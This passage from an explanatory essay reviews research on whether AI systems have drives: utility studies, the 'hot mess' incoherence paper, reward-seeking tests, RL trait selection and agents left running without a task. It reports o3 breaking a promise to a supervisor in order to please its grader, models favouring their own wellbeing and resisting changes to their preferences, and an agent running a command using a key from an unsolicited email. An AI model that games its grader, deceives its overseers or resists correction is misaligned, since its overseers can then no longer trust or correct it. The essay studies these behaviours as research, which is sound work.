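Φ turns a number into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the formula gives 50%. If their averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, it gives about 84% for the outcome with the higher average. If one set of averages and variances predicts most of a model's choices, the model has something like a utility function.

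These predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer cycles like the one with the apples, oranges and pears. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences changed, though the researchers say this doesn't show that models resist such changes.

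Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AI. Their results show that the answers aren't just noise, but consistency is weak evidence of wanting. A model with better geographical knowledge will also rank cities by population more consistently, but that doesn't show that it wants cities to be big. A model could rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people, or a certain kind of person, would rank them. The instructions also forced the models to pick one option, so they couldn't answer that they valued American and Japanese lives equally.

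The study therefore measures preferences that models state when asked. Even to choose a painting, a model only had to name it. To find out whether a preference is also a drive, researchers would have to test whether the model gives up something else to satisfy it during an unrelated task.

### A hot mess

Soares's argument predicts that a system must hold to a target to succeed at long tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what happens when systems fail at them. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times may be pursuing the wrong target. One that gives a different wrong answer each time is a "hot mess" and doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. They separated the two kinds of failure with a standard formula:

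error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have nothing in common.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and a family of Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, they also compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate.

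Size had mixed effects on incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were at least as incoherent as smaller models, though that result was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of various sizes to find the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

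The researchers expect that capable AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Several critics think this claim is too strong. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error comes from variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent even though it is hardly ever wrong. The essay adds that a rock is extremely coherent by the same measure. One of the researchers replied that a rock has no score until someone specifies what it is supposed to do.

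*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't establish the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that incoherence covers at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports a suggestion by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. On that view, a system with a total ability of 1,000 that applies only a tenth of it coherently still outdoes one with an ability of 50 that applies all of it.

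The study measures how systems fail at assigned goals, so it can't detect a drive unless the drive leads to wrong answers, and it provides little evidence about systems that succeed. Its results fit Soares's argument fairly well. Hägele and colleagues note that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. Suppose each step adds a random error of about 1. After 100 steps, a system that never corrects itself will typically be about 10 off target. One that removes half its accumulated error before each step will typically be about 1.2 off. A system that reliably finishes long tasks therefore probably has some way of correcting its course, which Soares would call wanting.

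### Learning to please the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores a model's work. A model might learn to do the work well or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards good work, so they are hard to tell apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do so by changing what the model believes about its grader.

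They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader prefers a certain style of programming and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate what they had read. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often they used the style:

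gap = rate when the grader likes it and users don't − rate when users like it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

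They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, the gap changed comparatively little.

Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one of them favouring honesty and the other favouring finishing the task:

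| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

This comes much closer to showing a drive than the other two studies do. Nobody had told the model to please its grader, and it did so against what it took to be its developers' wishes. The tendency also appeared in tasks as different as choosing a programming style and keeping a promise. But Højmark and colleagues say their results hold only for the kinds of tasks they tested, and their method doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

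Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that a model might want something close to reward, such as being the model that people deploy. A model that wants a high score on its current task has nothing to gain by acting between tasks, but one that wants people to deploy it might benefit.

The o3 results also don't show that ability itself produces the tendency, because the later version was more capable but had also spent longer in the kind of training that rewards pleasing a grader. The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect didn't appear, possibly because different models go through different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning.

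### Which traits training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes *trait selection decomposition*, a mathematical framework that Teun van der Weij and colleagues published in December 2026 to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations they had previously only argued about. One such explanation, from the essay *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

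A simplified example, which isn't the essay's own calculation, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either with a habit suited to that task or by working out what the grader wants. Each habit starts out 1,000 times stronger than working out what the grader wants, and each success makes the method that produced it 10% stronger. If there is only one kind of task and each method succeeds 100 times, both grow at the same rate, so the habit stays 1,000 times stronger. But if there are 100 kinds of task, each habit succeeds only once, while working out what the grader wants still succeeds 100 times. It grows by a factor of about 13,800 while each habit grows by a factor of 1.1, and ends up about 12 times stronger than any of them.

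*Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in a toy model, where training that was varied enough let reward-seeking take over even when it was initially very rare. How common a motivation is at the start still matters, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also emphasises, so two developers could use similar training and get different results.

If real training works this way, that is a better reason than Soares's to expect drives in capable systems. Developers make models broadly capable by training them on many kinds of task, and the same variety favours motivations that carry over between tasks. The link between ability and wanting would then come from the training that produces the ability, and it would be weaker for a system that learned only to predict, like Bengio's.

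Van der Weij and colleagues' framework covers traits of any kind, including habits that involve no wanting, so it can't by itself show that a trait is a drive. Puria (2026) warns in *Puria's Shortform* against confusing what a model does with what motivates it, since training that rewards an action may strengthen any of several motivations for it. Training acts only on what a model does during tasks, and an urge to start something between tasks would neither raise nor lower the model's score. Training therefore would not directly encourage such an urge, or remove one that arose as a side effect.

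## What AI systems do when given no task

Kaplan and Boudry predicted that an AI system with nothing to do would simply wait. Since 2025, several research groups have tested something close to this prediction by leaving AI systems running for hours or weeks without a task. Most of the systems stayed active, but the researchers' instructions explain much of this activity.

### No input and no task

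A model that receives no input is in a different position from a model that is running but has no task. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe a language model in use as a fixed function:

p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_<t is all the text so far, x_t is the next token (a word or part of a word), and θ stands for the model's internal settings, which are fixed after training. The function gives the probability of each possible next token. The model computes nothing unless a program supplies text and runs the calculation.

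A chatbot does nothing between messages, as Boudry says, but this is not evidence about whether it has goals. A model with a strong drive would also do nothing if no program were running it, just as an ambitious person does nothing under general anaesthetic.

To find out what a model does without a task, researchers have to keep it running. They usually write a program that calls the model, carries out the action it selects, adds the result to the model's input and calls it again. Some systems also have a "heartbeat", a timer that calls the model at set intervals. The program determines when the model runs but not what it does, so the model can still stay idle by waiting or by replying with a single dot.

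Such a loop isn't entirely neutral, though. Developers train models to respond usefully to whatever they receive, so a model may treat even an empty reminder as a request to act.

### What would count as self-initiated

Section 7 suggested asking how far the start of an activity depends on the system's own states. In these experiments a program starts the model each time, so the useful evidence is what the model does once it is running. Four things would suggest that an activity comes from the model itself:

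- It continues when researchers change the wording of the prompt.
- The model returns to it after an interruption, or when someone suggests doing something else.
- The model isn't simply following an instruction to be active.
- The model isn't simply continuing the text as a human writer probably would.

Imitation is the hardest of these to judge, because people imitate too. A child who takes up football because her friends play it still decides for herself to go out and practise. But a language model has been trained on many stories about machines that become conscious and wonder what they are. If someone tells it that it is a free machine, it may continue such a story without any interest in what it is.

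### Six models told to explore

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. During a cycle, the model could save notes to a permanent memory or send a message to a human operator, and its last reply became a private note to itself for the next cycle. It couldn't run code or do anything outside the system.

Szeider sorted the runs by what the models spent their time on, and didn't class any run as idle:

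| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one run, o3 studied how ants find routes and designed an algorithm in which simulated ants also mark bad routes. It wrote a program to test the idea and, since it couldn't run the program, found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In another run, Gemini predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its own notes instead and then planned a better version of the experiment.

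The prompt stated that the models had no task and could do what they wanted. However, it also stated that they "must proactively choose what to explore", so a model that did nothing would have been disobeying. The study therefore shows only what each model tends to do when asked to be active, and can't show whether it would be active without being asked.

The differences between models are more informative, because every model had the same prompt. GPT-5 and o3 chose a project in every run, and Opus always turned to philosophy. Szeider's low-randomness settings may have made each model's three runs more alike, but Grok did something different each time even with randomness set to zero. Training has probably given some of these models a stable tendency toward a particular kind of activity when they have no task.

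Szeider used only one prompt, so we don't know whether a different one would produce the same tendencies. The operator could also change a run's direction. When the operator questioned a link that Opus had made between a theorem in logic and its own nature, Opus replied that it did tend to make connections because they were attractive, and moved on to scientific theories of consciousness. The operator's influence is less of a concern for o3, which sent the operator fewer than one message per run on average.

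Szeider thinks the most likely explanation for the philosophising is that the models learned from human writing. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, found more direct evidence of imitation. They told a small language model to invent its own tasks when a user didn't provide one. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and a program for spotting prime numbers, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. It explored its surroundings only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often read the same files repeatedly. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it might set itself the same task again. This model seems to have been continuing a familiar kind of list, though larger models may well choose more interesting tasks.

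None of Szeider's 18 agents asked for more abilities or tried to keep going after its session ended. That supports Kaplan's view that such systems don't come with an urge to survive, though ten cycles gave them little time to show one.

### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave their agents less direction. They put AI coding assistants in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. In the main experiment, 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours there, each on its own copy of the island. Nobody gave them a task, told them to invent one or scored them. Every hour, the researchers reset the island and restarted the agent, which kept only the files it had written.

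The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes into towers and bowled the rock at rows of pins. One spent most of an hour spelling its name in cubes. Later it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial to it. Another agent reported a record of 50 juggling cycles, then checked the timings and found that the cubes had never really left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

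A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as naturally curious and easily bored. To test the file's effect, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without it and with a much shorter prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities. None of the other studies has better evidence that activity like this can still occur under a different prompt.

But all the agents needed a lot of encouragement to keep going. They often ended their turn and waited, and a program replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The five agents with the shorter prompt seem to have received this message too. In earlier trials, agents left running for several hours became less active and got stuck in idle loops, so the researchers restarted them every hour. One agent built a spiral galaxy out of cubes, wrote that it was resting on the edge of it, and answered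 the next few reminders with a single dot.

Without the automatic replies, many of the agents would presumably have stopped early, rather like the patients in Section 8 who needed repeated prompting. How much the agents did also depended on the model. Five agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent more time resting and working on their files than acting on the island. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on measures of playfulness over the first ten hours.

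The agents did well at returning to an activity after an interruption. One drew a new picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. When it restarted, it read its list of earlier pictures and chose something that wasn't on the list, such as a butterfly or an hourglass. The agent had written that list itself, so its next action depended partly on its own states, even though a program had restarted it.

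Imitation probably explains why the agents chose bowling, basketball and Christmas trees, but it can't explain everything they learned, because no human text described this island. Six of the agents discovered that they could throw a cube much higher mid-jump. The researchers hadn't known this was possible. One of these agents landed a cube on the island's highest point in 60 seconds. When the researchers deleted every mention of the trick from its notes, it took 19 minutes.

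### When the instructions change

Changing the instructions had a much larger effect in *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. In its simulated world, 20 agents, all running the same language model, each start with 50 units of energy and lose one unit per turn. They can eat, talk, share or steal energy, reproduce, and leave notes for others to read and edit. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or after 100 turns, and a run ends when the population dies out or after 3,000 turns.

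The researchers ended the prompt in different ways and ran each version five times:

| End of the prompt | Average time the population lasted | Average notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about motivation | 1,589.8 turns | 2.33 |
| The agent has no set goal and can choose its own | 1,671.4 turns | 5.31 |
| The agent has a desire to create and innovate | 107.8 turns | 9.62 |

Without any motivational instruction, the populations lasted nearly as long as they did when the agents were invited to choose a goal. No agent could live for more than 100 turns, so the populations must have gone on eating and reproducing for many generations without being told to. But even this version of the prompt described each agent as an autonomous living being that would die without energy, and gave it personality traits that included a reproductive drive. Each agent also had to choose an action every turn,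 though it could choose to stay put. These details could easily suggest the goal of staying alive.

The prompt about creativity told the agents to balance survival with creative expression, but they mostly wrote notes and neglected food and reproduction, and their populations hardly outlasted a single lifetime. If the agents had a drive to survive in the sense of Section 9, rather than just following a suggestion, we would expect it to hold up better against a few sentences about creativity. Agents also wrote less than half as many notes without the invitation to choose a goal.

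*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents on the real internet for about 12 weeks. A periodic signal, called a heartbeat, woke the agents, which could post online, write programs, and talk to people and one another. Each agent paid its own running costs from a limited budget. The researchers counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous 15 minutes.

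At first, nearly all the agents' messages were replies. But their software's default prompt described them as personal assistants, included the line "You have no independent goals" and encouraged them to stay silent when idle. In late April the researchers replaced these instructions with a description of the agents as artificial life, living in the real world. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply and came to outnumber replies.

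It is hard to tell what caused this striking change. Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the study and say they can't cleanly separate what the agents developed for themselves from the effect of the new description. The early silence is just as hard to interpret, because the agents may only have been following the default prompt. The 15-minute rule is also generous, since an agent that woke up and answered a 20-minute-old message would count as acting spontaneously.

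The agents were fairly easy to steer. One built a game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for it. Another accepted a digital access key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. The agents later began recording how much they trusted each contact, which may have made them harder to distract.

Some of the agents' activity lasted. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another collected its essays into a book and sold a copy for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned without being assigned a task. The agents' self-directed writing also became easier to tell apart over the first weeks, though this partly reflects the notes each agent wrote about itself and reread every time it woke.

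They still looked after their own interests poorly. Early on, one agent spent most of its daily budget waking every five minutes overnight and going back to sleep. None earned enough to cover its costs, and the researchers eventually gave each one $15 a day. Masumori and colleagues blame this partly on websites designed for human users, but also observe that a language model is much better at solving a problem someone gives it than at finding the problems it would need to solve to keep itself going.

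### Whether the agents are curious

Many of these agents said they were curious, and some behaved as if they were. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents don't explore out of curiosity. When an agent tries something new, it has sampled one of the possible next steps that the fixed function at its core produced. Raising the randomness makes the agent try more varied things but doesn't make it more curious about the world.

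They reserve the word "curious" for a system that does four things:

1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions as it observes what happens.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations are no longer in its context.

A system that is curious in an open-ended way must also choose what to investigate.

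Suppose an agent can watch one of two lights, each of which is red or green at any moment. The first changes at random, so the agent will never predict it correctly more than half the time. The second follows a hidden rule, and after 20 observations the agent can predict it correctly 90% of the time. An agent that looked for surprises would watch the random light forever. One that looked for improvement in its predictions would watch the second, where its accuracy rises by 40 percentage points. One that only sampled might watch either, without estimating what it would learn.

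One objection is that language models do learn while running, since their predictions improve as evidence builds up in the text, even though their weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but reply that it doesn't make the model choose actions in order to learn, and that the improvement disappears when the text no longer fits in the model's context.

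The island agents are a harder case for this argument, because they kept notes of what they had learned from one session to the next. Some also seemed to act in order to learn. One agent noticed that its throws went higher when it was jumping, and guessed that the cube inherited the agent's speed. It then threw a cube while falling, since the cube should go less high if the guess was right, and it did.

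Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a test for curiosity. Researchers could offer an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the one it would learn more from. They would then remove the signal meant to make it curious and check that the preference disappears. The island study included no such test, so it is still an open question whether its agents were curious.

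Even if these systems aren't curious, they could still initiate some of their activity themselves, because curiosity is only one reason to start something. People also act from habit, or because they like to finish a set. The agent that drew 25 pictures may have been doing something more like finishing a set.

Engineers can also build systems that come closer to curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which writes hypotheses about its surroundings, revises them based on what it observes, and chooses actions using signals such as its prediction error. They think it satisfies all four conditions, although people still decide what kind of hypothesis it generates.

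### Agents built to take the initiative

Developers can also build initiative into an agent. Masumori and colleagues built their agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services and other tools. OpenClaw has a built-in "heartbeat", a recurring signal that lets an agent start work before anyone writes to it.

Software like this shows that an AI system can act without waiting for a message, but not that the model inside has goals of its own. A developer can make a chatbot proactive by giving it a timer, access to someone's email and an instruction to look for ways to help. Without them, it would go back to waiting for a message.

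The initiative can still be useful regardless of where it came from. An agent that an engineer had told to check public measurements every morning for anything alarming might have noticed the failing dam in Section 7 in time.
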